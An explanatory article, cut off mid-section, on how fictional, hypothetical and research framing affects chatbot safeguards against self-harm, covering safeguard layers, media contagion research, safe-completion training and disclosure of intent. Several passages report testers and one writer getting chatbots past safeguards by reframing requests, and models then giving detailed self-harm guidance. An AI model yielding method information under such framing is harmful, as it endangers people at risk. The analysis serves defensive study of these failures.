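# Fictional and hypothetical framing and chatbot safeguards against self-harm

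## Chatbots, self-harm safeguards and fictional framing

People sometimes ask chatbots about suicide and self-harm through a fictional or hypothetical frame. A fictional frame presents the request as part of a story, script, poem or game, while a hypothetical frame presents it as a supposition, thought experiment or academic question. Companies that run chatbots have built safeguards, meaning any measures that keep a chatbot from assisting self-harm or steer a person to help. Framing makes all of these safeguards harder to apply, because a writer and a person in danger can type the same sentence, and some writers are themselves in danger.

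A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a type of neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. A developer trains the model on very large quantities of text until it predicts well which word or fragment of a word comes next. To produce an answer, the software repeats that prediction, each time using the conversation so far as input. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The model cannot observe the user, so its answers depend on the text of the conversation, any instructions and notes the company adds, and the tendencies it acquired in training.

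Nearly one in five adolescents and young adults in the United States report using AI chatbots for mental health advice or support, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026). Some companies sell chatbots built for mental health, but *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that general-purpose chatbots remain the default for many people in crisis. People also use these general-purpose chatbots to draft cover letters and crime novels. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege in court that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal ideation, and OpenAI denies responsibility, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*.

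### Four layers of safeguard

The most basic safeguard is training. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond supportively when someone writes of wanting to hurt themselves, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Anthropic, the company behind Claude, wrote in a December 2025 post on user wellbeing that it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers during training. It bases what counts as appropriate on both people's preferences and its own idea of Claude's character. OpenAI has added a technique called safe completions, which trains a model to give a partial or high-level answer where full detail could be unsafe. This matters a good deal for fiction, where most of a request is often harmless. OpenAI also concedes that safety training can degrade as a conversation grows long,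 and writing a chapter of a novel can take many messages.

Besides training a model, a company can give it written instructions, usually called the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude.ai includes guidance on sensitive conversations. A company can change its system prompt without retraining the model, and other firms that build services on the same model can write their own, so it may behave differently across products. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, so its published scores describe a slightly different setup from the product people use.

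A classifier is a model that labels text, in this case by whether it shows possible self-harm risk. OpenAI uses classifiers to detect answers that go against the model's safety training, and its system then blocks those answers. Anthropic uses a classifier to scan active conversations on Claude.ai for moments when a user might need support, and displays a banner when it detects one. Both kinds can make mistakes. OpenAI admits that some content it meant to block has got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

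The banner belongs to the outermost layer, the product features a company builds around the conversation. Claude.ai's banner points to helplines and trained counsellors through ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. ChatGPT suggests breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature, available since May 2026, that lets an adult name a friend, relative or carer whom OpenAI may notify if automated systems and trained reviewers find cause for concern.

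One message can trigger some of these layers and not others. Under Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, the banner appears for fiction that centres on suicide as well as for users who seem to be in distress. Detection also covers people who ask how to help somebody else. A novelist may therefore get a draft scene and a helpline number together, even though no one has assessed whether the novelist is at risk. The banner is a minor inconvenience to the writer and might reach someone who needs it. The content of the scene is a separate matter. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that models still help with suicide-related creative tasks when a user's distress should be apparent.

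### Suicide, suicidal ideation and self-injury

Moutier's clinical reference article *Suicidal Behavior* defines suicide as death from an act of self-harm intended to be lethal. Suicidal ideation is thinking about, considering or planning suicide, and suicidal intent is the intention to end one's life. Non-suicidal self-injury lacks that intent by definition. People may injure themselves to relieve acute emotional pain, so the treatment is different. But self-injury and suicidal thoughts often occur in the same person over time, and Saltz and Leibowicz count past self-injury and past suicide attempts among the most reliable indicators of later risk.

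Saltz and Leibowicz describe a range of risk that runs from self-injury without suicidal intent, through a passive wish to be dead, to active ideation, planning, intent, preparation and attempt. People can move along this range in either direction, sometimes within a single conversation. Even clinicians cannot predict with any certainty who will act. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Clinicians can at least ask about a patient's past, while most chatbots have no access to it. Calling someone "in danger" therefore describes thoughts or intentions that are real at the time of writing and does not predict what the person will do.

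### Four frames

When a user asks for a story, the model writes as an author would. It produces a text with characters, which the user can discuss from outside the story and ask the model to revise.

In role-play, the model, the user or both speak as characters instead of discussing the story from outside it, so the chatbot's reply to a character is also its reply to a person. If the user's character expresses a wish to die, the wording alone doesn't show whether the user is still playing the part.

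In a hypothetical, the user asks the model to suppose something or to treat a question as academic. This separates the question from any particular person, without the need for characters or a plot. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study in which testers reframed requests about self-harm as hypothetical or academic. Many models then answered as if the conversation contained no statement of risk, although it did.

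The remaining frame is a question asked for research or "for a friend". The user claims that the need is real but comes from their work or from somebody else. Such claims are often true, since students write about suicide prevention and people seek advice when a friend has frightened them. The model usually cannot check.

In practice, the frames overlap. Northeastern's researchers at one point posed as a young adult novelist who needed information about postpartum depression for a book, which combines a research purpose with a fictional one. Saltz and Leibowicz mention the writer Django Ellenhorn, whose autobiographical essay recounts how he got past a chatbot's safeguards during active suicidal ideation. They call his approach role-play, although he told the chatbot his purpose was research. The literature uses these labels loosely, so two tests of "role-play" may have tried quite different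 things.

### One chapter, three senders

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a chapter in which a character dies by suicide. At least three kinds of people might send that request.

A novelist might. There is a manuscript, the plot has led to this death, and the novelist wants the chapter to ring true.

A person in danger might send the same request without having a manuscript. The chapter is then a pretext for getting method information, meaning details that would help someone carry out self-harm, regardless of who speaks them or the genre they appear in. Ellenhorn's essay shows that a person who uses a pretext can also be a professional writer.

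A person in danger might also send such a request while sincerely writing about themselves, through a character who shares their job or marriage and their feelings. The person does want the chapter and has not told the chatbot anything false.

It is tempting to treat the whole problem as one of honesty, as if a system needed only to tell true purposes from false ones. The person writing about themselves breaks that scheme. Imagine a perfect lie detector attached to the chatbot. It would clear the novelist and catch the person with the pretext. It would also clear the person writing about themselves, since the purpose they gave is the true one, and they would go on unnoticed. General suspicion of fiction does no better, because it treats two truthful people as liars, one of whom is in danger. Whether the stated purpose is true and whether the person is at risk are separate questions, and the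 answers can combine in any way:

| | The chapter is real | The chapter is a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| **In danger** | A person writing about themselves | A person seeking method information |
| **Not in danger** | A novelist | A tester posing as a writer |

Much of the evidence on framing comes from red-teaming, in which testers like the one in the last cell deliberately try to make a system fail. Zuromski and colleagues found that studies of chatbots and suicide risk rely almost entirely on prompts that researchers wrote, mostly for single exchanges. These studies show how a model responds to a given frame, but the people in the top row may write quite differently from a tester imitating them. None of the studies in the review followed what happened to real young users afterwards.

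A person's purpose can also change as they write. Someone can begin a chapter as a novelist and find, some pages in, that they have come to share the character's reasons for self-harm. Even a reader who knows the writer may be unsure whether this has happened. Sarah Schwettmann, chief scientist of Transluce, the nonprofit that ran the evaluation behind the Axios story, told Axios that a friend had shared their own suicide fiction, which Claude had been writing and which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. The anecdote does not establish that the friend was in danger, and the fiction alone could hardly have shown whether they were.

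### How many people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Northeastern University puts this at around one million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but did not update the share. If 0.15% still held, that would be at least 1.35 million people a week.

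OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially. Such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can shift the result considerably, and a detector that finds a useful portion of them will also flag some people wrongly. Fiction adds an uncertainty that the company's post does not address. A novelist's chapter might count towards the 0.15%, while a person in danger who speaks only through a character might go uncounted. The estimate therefore gives a rough size for the group at risk but does not show how many of them used fictional or hypothetical framing.

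Anthropic sorts its single-message tests into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous requests. The ambiguous group includes fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress, so the chapter request belongs there. The Claude models that were current in December 2025 responded appropriately to more than 98% of the clearly concerning requests and refused fewer than 0.1% of the benign ones. Anthropic's post gives no separate score for the ambiguous group.

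OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something else after signs of distress. But a request for a chapter of fiction may be the user's first message, which leaves the system with very little context. A full answer could give method information to someone using fiction as a pretext. A flat refusal fails a novelist who sends the same request, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself be a harm. Specialists do not always agree on what a good answer looks like either. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

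## Depicting a suicide and giving usable information

Most sentences in a chapter about a suicide carry little risk, so a model asked to help with one can write those and leave out the few that carry a lot, instead of answering in full or refusing outright. To do that, it has to distinguish four things that such a story can contain: suicide as a theme, method information, encouragement or glorification, and text that the user could copy and use in their own life.

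### What the chapter contains

Suppose the novelist's character is Daniel, a schoolteacher whose sister finds him dead. The theme includes his death, the months before it and its effect on her. Suicide-prevention organisations do not ask writers to avoid any of this. Samaritans' *Guidance for depictions of suicide and self-harm in literature*, which the British helpline charity developed in consultation with the Society of Authors, is meant to help writers avoid harmful content without deterring them from the subject. A chatbot that refused the theme outright would be stricter than the charity.

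The chapter would give method information if it explained how Daniel died in enough detail for a reader to follow, but the scene doesn't need that. His sister lets herself in with the spare key, calls his name and sees his pupils' essays on the table, all of them marked. The chapter then skips eleven days to her phone call with the library about his overdue books, when she can't bring herself to say why he hasn't returned them. The reader learns that Daniel is dead and how his sister is coping, but nothing about the method.

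Encouragement is harder to locate because it doesn't have to appear in any single sentence. Daniel may believe that his family will be better off without him, and a novel about suicidal thinking could hardly leave such beliefs out. The problem arises when the plot proves him right, so that the colleagues who ignored him repent and everyone he asked for help turns out to have been useless. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) describes similar criticism of *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a teenage girl's suicide. Critics objected that the series portrayed seeking help as futile and suggested that a suicide might benefit other people.

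Daniel might also leave his sister a farewell note. It develops his character in the manuscript, but somebody could change the names and leave it for a real sister, even if it doesn't mention a method or glorify suicide.

How much the fictional frame matters depends on the content. It matters a great deal for the theme, because writing about a death is different from wanting one. It also matters for encouragement, because a writer can give a character a speech that would be dangerous as advice and then refute it in the next chapter. It makes no difference for method information. For a suicide note, it matters only as long as the user keeps the note within the story.

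### The argument for one limit

The claim about method information is the one that most needs defending, because it asks a model to treat a novelist's request and a bare question alike in one respect. It runs as follows:

1. The limit on method information exists because of what a reader could do with it.
2. Accurate method information is equally usable whether a narrator, a character or the chatbot itself supplies it.
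3. A fictional frame changes who is speaking and why, but leaves the information as it was.
4. So the limit should not depend on whether a request has a fictional frame.

Protecting users from self-harm is enough reason for a limit, and a fictional framing does not weaken that reason. A company can also have other motives, such as not wanting to appear to endorse suicide, and fiction may well weaken those.

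Information is equally usable whoever says it, but the speaker does matter for much else that people do with words. An actor who utters a threat on stage threatens nobody, because a threat depends on the speaker meaning it. But if a character reads out a good bread recipe, the audience can follow it at home.

A fictional frame does alter the information when a novelist makes up the details, but those details could still injure someone who tried them. A writer who wants a realistic chapter may also ask for accuracy, and a person using the chapter as a pretext certainly will.

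This conclusion does not imply that everyone who asks is equally at risk, or that a request for a chapter should get the same reply as a bare question. The novelist should still get a chapter. The conclusion also leaves open exactly where the limit lies. Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) advises journalists to avoid reporting the method at all, whereas a limit on details that would help someone carry it out lets a novelist say in general terms how a character died. OpenAI's chief executive takes roughly the second approach for adults in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), writing that the model should by default give no instructions for suicide but should help with a story that depicts one.

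### "They could find it anyway"

Annika Marie Schoene and Cansu Canca, who tested several chatbots, argue in Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions* that chatbots change how easily a person can use method information, even though it is available elsewhere. This responds to the usual objection that withholding the information only gets in the way of writers, since anyone with a search engine can find it. The models they tested produced detailed guidance very quickly, tailored it to personal details, and put some of it in a more convenient form than even research would call for. Doctors, journalists and search engines have at least some protections around the subject.

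Canca adds that delay itself is valuable because self-harm can be impulsive. Samaritans notes that most people who attempt suicide survive and get another chance at support and treatment, which information about more lethal methods can take away. Neither source measures what happens when a chatbot withholds an answer and the user has to look elsewhere, so it is unclear how many lives the delay saves.

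If the information really is a short search away, withholding it delays a novelist by only a few minutes, but that delay could matter far more to someone in a crisis.

### Does realism need the detail?

A writer might answer that vagueness about death is a kind of dishonesty. The makers of *13 Reasons Why* held a version of this view. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) reports that they showed a character's suicide in graphic detail because they believed it would disturb and deter viewers. Netflix later removed the scene.

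The details that make a fictional suicide believable are mostly different from the details a reader could copy. The marked essays on Daniel's table, for example, help make the death believable. Morgan (2020), an author who worked on the Samaritans guidelines, thinks writers who learn of the risk would want to find ways to write "equally powerfully and creatively" without that risk.

There are exceptions, since a detective plot may depend on exactly how somebody died, and a novel narrated by a pathologist may need technical language throughout. A model can help these writers work out who knew what and when, or write in the pathologist's voice, while leaving out the details that someone could use to attempt suicide. The writer can ask an expert adviser about those details or decide that the book doesn't need them. Some books will lose something, but those details are a small part of what a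 novelist wants from a chatbot.

### What happens after a story reaches the public

Media research partly tests the argument by examining what people do after they read or see a story about suicide. Researchers call a rise in suicides after such stories the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel about a young man who kills himself, which reportedly led other young men to do the same. The best evidence for the effect comes from news coverage rather than fiction.

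In a 2020 *BMJ* meta-analysis, *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled studies that compared the number of suicides in a population before and after media reports of real deaths. They found 31 studies and based their main results on the 20 with a moderate risk of bias. After reports of a celebrity's suicide, the suicide rate rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%), typically over about four weeks. Where the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). General reporting showed no clear association with suicide rates. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% change, with a confidence interval that included zero.

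The 30% figure is consistent with people picking up method information from a story and acting on it. It doesn't mean that total suicides rose by 30%, because some people who would have died anyway may have changed method. The individual studies also varied widely, there were signs of publication bias, and the meta-analysis left out fiction.

The evidence on fiction is much thinner. A 2021 review by Niederkrotenthaler and several of the same colleagues found 12 usable studies of television and film, six on suicides and six on suicide attempts. Only two of the studies on suicides reached the moderate standard. Both were about *13 Reasons Why*, and together they showed an increase of 18% (9% to 27%). The two better studies on attempts showed an increase of 33%, but the interval ran from a 16% fall to a 109% rise, so they could not establish an effect in either direction. Many of the older dramas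 mixed deaths with rescues or left the outcome unclear, which makes them hard to compare. Studies of whole populations also cannot show whether the people who died had watched the programme.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

So the estimate for fiction depends on a single series, and researchers disagree about its effect. Netflix released the whole first season on 31 March 2017. Bridge and colleagues used monthly US death counts from 2013 to 2017 to test whether suicides rose after the release by more than the existing trend and seasonal pattern would predict. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, the rate in April was 29% higher than expected (9% to 53%). A forecasting model estimated 195 additional deaths between April and December. The study found no significant change in older age groups. The researchers also checked homicides, in case a wider disturbance was raising both kinds of death, and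 found no significant change.

The researchers had expected girls to be affected most, because the main character is a girl, but the increase was statistically significant only in boys.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, analysed the same data after removing the long-term trend, which was curving upwards for boys, and the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. Suicides among boys still rose in April, but they had been just as high in March, when the series was available for only one day. Romer found no significant increase among boys over the three months after the release. Among girls, the April rise was small and not statistically significant.

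Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) pointed out in their reply, *Formal Comment*, that Romer had reproduced their April result and had ignored seasonal variation, which their own models included. Netflix had been showing trailers to young people throughout March. A boy in the series also attempts suicide, so boys could identify with a character of their own sex.

Romer found this implausible. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), he argued that a trailer was unlikely to have as strong an effect as the series itself, and noted that Google searches for suicide-related topics had not noticeably increased before 6 April. He also argued that the forecasting model assumed a straight-line trend and so underestimated a rise among boys that was already getting steeper.

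Other studies have produced conflicting results. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review of research on the series, includes a 2019 Ontario study that found 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in the nine months after the release, an 18% increase, with rises in both sexes. It also includes later work by Romer on Americans aged 10 to 29, which found no effect after accounting for seasons and longer trends.

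The rise in March is the hardest finding for Bridge and colleagues to explain. If the trailers caused it, that would count against blaming the graphic scene, which nobody had yet seen. The Ontario study found no increase in deaths by the method the series showed. So even if *13 Reasons Why* raised the number of suicides, the evidence does not single out method information as the reason. The cause could have been young viewers' identification with the character, or the suggestion that help is useless. The case for leaving method information out of fiction therefore relies on the findings about news and on the premise that such information is equally usable in news and in fiction.

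### Stories of coping

A story may also protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, and have tested it with stronger methods, mostly randomised trials. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined individual data from trials in which some participants saw a story about getting through a suicidal crisis and others saw something unrelated to suicide. The main analysis covered six trials and 569 people with some vulnerability to suicide. Suicidal ideation was lower in those who saw the hopeful story, by 0.22 of a standard deviation (0.04 to 0.39), a small effect. The trials followed people for four weeks at most and gave no clear evidence that the stories made people more willing to seek help.

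The trials compared unrelated material with accounts of recovery that did not include a suicide or a near-fatal attempt. They can't show what happens when a chatbot turns a tragedy into a story of survival against the writer's wishes, so they don't justify giving Daniel a last-minute rescue. They do give a reason to suggest that he survives if the writer hasn't decided how the chapter ends.

Fiction can also affect people differently. Romer describes a survey on the second season of *13 Reasons Why*, in which some vulnerable viewers who watched to the end seemed to benefit, while those who stopped partway seemed to do worse. Viewers chose when to stop, so the survey cannot show that stopping caused the difference. Still, a writer who leaves the hopeful part for the last chapter can't count on every reader reaching it.

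### Advice to dramatists and novelists

Public-health bodies have used findings like these to write safe messaging guidance on how to speak about suicide without adding to the risk. The World Health Organization publishes separate guidance for drama and for news. Its booklet for people working on stage and screen, *Preventing suicide* (2019), aims for accurate and appropriate portrayals that do as much good and as little harm as possible. For journalists and editors, WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023) recommends stories of people who overcome difficulties after a suicidal crisis. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues urge the entertainment industry to follow the existing guidelines by leaving out portrayals of methods, showing that help is available and including characters who cope with suicidal thoughts without making an attempt.

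Samaritans' *Guidance for covering suicide and self-harm in drama* warns writers and producers that audiences can identify strongly with a suicidal character and the character's situation. The charity also advises on scripts. In 2012 its staff worked with the writers of the British youth drama *Hollyoaks* to change a storyline. Vulnerable viewers could find support online during the episodes.

Some of Samaritans' advice to journalists would also suit Daniel's chapter. Samaritans asks them not to present a suicide as the result of a single cause or as a solution to someone's problems, and never to call a method quick or painless. Even a story of recovery can prompt imitation if it mentions the method. A model could apply most of this without making the chapter any less sad. For example, Daniel's sister can search his last term for the one thing that explains his suicide and not find it.

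Writers are understandably wary of such lists. The Society of Authors never tells writers what to write or how to write it, so it was apprehensive when Samaritans proposed a guide, according to its *safe and informed*. Samaritans' guidance is advisory, and an author can read it and decide otherwise. A chatbot's training leaves the author less choice, because the model may not write the passage. That is a good reason to apply the firm limit only to method information and offer the rest as suggestions.

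The guidance also assumes that the work will be published. A broadcaster must consider the most vulnerable person in an audience of millions, whereas a chapter written by a chatbot has only one reader at first, who asked for it and may have put a lot of themselves into the character.

### Safe-completion training

To follow any of this, a model must be able to answer part of a request. OpenAI's earlier safety training made that difficult because it taught models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness with two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. One read like a physics exercise and the other was blunter. OpenAI's o3 answered the first in full and refused the second, although the information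 would have been equally usable in both cases.

Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, shifts the focus from the user's intent to the safety of the answer. To create training examples, developers give a model a request and the relevant safety policy. The model reasons about the request and chooses one of three responses: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, or a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. The developers then train on these examples without the policy text, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

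Reinforcement learning follows. One scoring model rates each answer for safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another rates its helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's wellbeing and goals in some other way, for instance with a safer alternative. The reward is the product of the two:

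*r* = *h* × *s*

Daniel's chapter can illustrate this with invented scores. A vivid version with usable method information might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. The version that breaks off with the essays on the table might score 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8. Training would push the model towards that last version without anyone having to work out whether the user was really a novelist.

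Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points where the user's intent was unclear and by 10 where it was malicious. Because those models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained a second pair that differed only in their safety training. In this pair, safe-completion training improved safety on the unclear prompts and left it about the same on the rest. Human reviewers compared this pair on prompts about illicit behaviour and found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model 30% of the time.

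The prompts covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. Self-harm was not one of the categories, so the results are encouraging for Daniel's chapter but do not test it. Intent still matters under the policy on illicit behaviour. A user who states a clear intention to cause harm should get a refusal, even for general information that the policy would otherwise allow. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a different approach, preserving the point at which a model refuses but steering what it writes there towards explanation and constructive alternatives.

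### The farewell note

Safe-completion training suits method information because a scoring model can find it by reading the answer. But if the policy prohibits only method information, Daniel's note gets the full safety score of 1. The reward then depends entirely on helpfulness, so a moving, well-written note gets a higher reward than a clumsy one.

Writing a suicide note still carries risk. Samaritans asks journalists not to quote suicide notes because they can romanticise a death and lead vulnerable readers to identify with the person who died. A chatbot user might also mean to leave the note for someone. A finished note could be part of preparation, one of the stages of suicide risk described earlier.

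A policy that banned farewell notes in fiction would lead to over-refusal, where the model turns down safe and legitimate requests, because novels have contained such notes for centuries. A more flexible rule would have the model treat the note as it treated the method, including it in the story without writing it out in full. For example, Daniel's sister could read the first line, fold the paper and put it in her coat, and the chapter could stay with her, which would leave the user much less to copy.

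A short suicide note won't satisfy a novelist whose plot depends on the full text, and it can still be enough for someone who wants a real one. The scoring models in OpenAI's method receive the user's prompt as well as the answer, so an earlier remark about the user's own plans could lower the safety score. If the request for the note is the first message, there is no such remark, and the same text could be used in a novel or as a real suicide note.

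## What a fictional purpose reveals about the person asking

When someone opens a conversation by asking for Daniel's farewell note and says it is for a novel, the chatbot has little else to judge the request by. The explanation is easy to make up and the chatbot cannot check it, but it may be true. Many people write fiction about suicide, and most of those who say they are doing so may well be sincere.

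Sincerity doesn't settle whether a person is at risk, though, and a stated purpose is weak evidence either way. A statement is evidence of risk or safety only to the extent that one group makes it more often than the other. In an invented example, 90% of the people who ask for a note like Daniel's and are not at risk mention a novel. So do 80% of those who are at risk, some because they are writing about themselves and some because they want the note. If a person's chance of being at risk was 5% beforehand, hearing about the novel would lower it to about 4.5%. If mentioning a novel reliably changed the chatbot's answer, it would be even weaker evidence, because anyone who needed a pretext would have a reason to mention one.

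### Intent the user has already disclosed

The situation is different if, before mentioning a novel, the user wrote that they wanted to hurt themselves. In *For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!*, Schoene and Canca (2025) argue that the chatbot should then stay protective, whatever purpose the user gives next. They saw several chatbots respond protectively to a disclosure and then answer the same question once the user called it academic.

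Their argument starts from the chatbots' first reply, which they think was right to refuse any help that could serve the user's intent. The chatbot became protective because of that intent, so it should stay protective for as long as it has reason to think the intent is still there. A new frame doesn't remove that reason. The user in their tests never took the disclosure back, for instance by explaining that it had been research all along, but asked for the same thing under another description. The disclosure and the new description can also both be true, since a person can want to die and be writing a novel.

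Schoene and Canca want a safety response that takes much more than a change of wording to bypass, though they don't ask for one that is impossible to bypass. They also want clear standards for which statements should trigger it. Those standards would need to be written carefully, because a novelist who says a chapter "will be the death of me" is only complaining about the writing.

If a chatbot withholds method information from everyone, a user's disclosure of suicidal intent doesn't change that limit, though it is a good reason to enforce it more carefully. The disclosure does matter for material whose risk depends on who receives it. A chatbot could reasonably write Daniel's suicide note for a stranger with a manuscript but decline to write it for someone who said an hour ago that they planned to die. The same applies to a long speech in which Daniel persuades himself that his family would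 be better off without him. The chatbot could still discuss the book with the person who disclosed a plan, and help with the sister's chapters.

Schoene and Canca acknowledge that anyone who intends harm can leave the disclosure out and begin with a pretext, and they name creative work among the pretexts that might succeed. Safeguards that persist after a disclosure therefore leave a gap, but people who do disclose their intent still need them, and some disclose because they want somebody to know.

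If one honest disclosure leads a chatbot to restrict its replies for weeks, users may learn not to make one. The chatbot would then lose the best evidence it was likely to get, and the user would lose a reply that might have led to help. It is unclear how often this would happen, but the possibility is a reason to keep lasting restrictions narrow and to reply to disclosures in a way that people would welcome.

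Schoene and Canca also suggest that a company could unlock some functions only for users with credentials for certain roles. This would replace a claim that nobody can check with one that somebody can, and it might suit clinicians or suicide researchers. Novelists have no licence, and even if they did, it would prove their occupation but not their state of mind. Django Ellenhorn, who got past a chatbot's safeguards during active suicidal ideation, is a writer and would have passed a check of his profession.

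### Denial and silence before a suicide

The objection about non-disclosure assumes that people in danger often keep it to themselves. Research on suicide supports this, though the headline figures need some interpretation.

*Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) reviewed the hospital records of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving. The records included what 50 of them had last told staff about suicidal thoughts, and 39 of those 50 (78%) had denied having any. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how often patients who survived gave the same answer. Some of the denials may have been true at the time, since patients' symptoms fluctuated a good deal over the final week and patients often seemed better briefly before the symptoms returned.

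*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) draws on much more evidence, pooling 71 studies of about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Roughly 60% of those who died had not expressed suicidal ideation at an earlier assessment. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was nearly 80%. Results ranged from 3% to 100% across studies, so the average is only a rough guide. It also doesn't measure concealment alone, because the studies that followed people forward in time did so for about nine years on average, and many of those who died may have had no suicidal thoughts to conceal when asked.

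A medical record that doesn't mention suicidality can be even weaker evidence of safety than a patient's denial, because nobody may have asked. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, a Swedish study of people who died by suicide, found that specialist services for physical illness had documented any suicidality in only 24% of them during their last two years. About a third had seen a doctor in those services in their last month, but most had no assessment of suicide risk.

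In a survey of 14,322 adults, *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 5% reported suicidal thoughts in the past year and that 48% of those people had not disclosed them. Yet the people who had not disclosed their thoughts still reported them on the questionnaire, which suggests that disclosure depends partly on who will read the answer. People might therefore tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor or a relative, although the survey did not cover chatbots.

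The wording of a question also affects the answer. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people answered no when asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves, but on follow-up questions 46 of them (14%) endorsed the thought that they should, or maybe should, kill themselves. They were not necessarily lying, because people differ in what they count as a serious thought. A chatbot that asks a single blunt question and accepts the answer could therefore miss suicidal thoughts.

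If someone doesn't mention suicidal thoughts, that offers little reassurance, but it isn't a warning sign either. The great majority of people who never mention such thoughts don't have them, and that includes people writing novels.

### What could count as a retraction

If a new frame doesn't retract a disclosure, something else presumably can, or the chatbot would treat a user as at risk permanently after one bad evening. The natural candidate is a correction, in which the user says that they didn't mean it or that the words were Daniel's. Unlike mentioning a novel, a correction contradicts the disclosure, but it is just as easy to type.

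The hospital records suggest that a patient's denial of suicidal thoughts is weak evidence of safety. Of the 76 patients, 49 had been admitted for suicidal thoughts or an attempt. Only 27 had been admitted for other reasons, so at least 12 of the 39 patients who denied suicidal thoughts had earlier been admitted for such thoughts or an attempt. Twenty-one patients also had a current "no-suicide contract", an agreement with staff not to harm themselves. Busch and colleagues accept that these contracts may help some patients, but conclude that clinicians cannot rely on them as a deterrent.

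A denial changes the odds little when people at risk deny it nearly as often as everyone else. Suppose a disclosure has raised the chance that a user is at risk to 50%. Suppose too that, if the chatbot checked, 95% of people not at risk would deny being at risk, as would 78% of those at risk, the rate in the hospital records. After the denial, the chance is still about 45%. The first two figures are invented and the third comes from a group whom the researchers selected because they had died, so the result is only an illustration.

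The rest of the conversation can make a user's correction much more convincing. If the user had spent forty messages writing about the character Daniel before the alarming sentence, and the sentence fits his voice and situation, the chatbot probably misread fiction as a disclosure, and the user has nothing to retract. A correction is less convincing if the user makes it right after a refusal and repeats the same request.

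Chatbots can also use restrictions that expire. Suicidal states often pass, and a temporary restriction doesn't require the chatbot to judge whether anyone is telling the truth. OpenAI takes this approach with the short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can carry into later conversations, which it keeps only for a limited period. It is harder to say how long that period should be. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman studied the last 30 days of 157 patients who died by suicide, comparing those who had denied suicidal ideation when last asked with those who had acknowledged it. For most of the 157, clinicians had charted earlier suicidal ideation or an earlier attempt, and that history was available regardless of the patient's latest answer.

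A sensible compromise would be to accept a correction in stages, starting with whatever would do the least harm if the correction were false. The chatbot could stop repeating its concern and go straight back to the sister's chapters, but hold off on writing the full farewell note. If the novelist was telling the truth, they would be missing only one page, which they can write themselves.

### Genuine and simulated suicide notes

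The writing itself may reveal whether the person is suicidal. Researchers have tested a version of this idea for decades, using suicide notes. Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow collected 33 genuine notes, written between 1945 and 1953, from the Los Angeles County coroner. They matched each with a note by a volunteer who was not suicidal but was asked to write as if planning to die.

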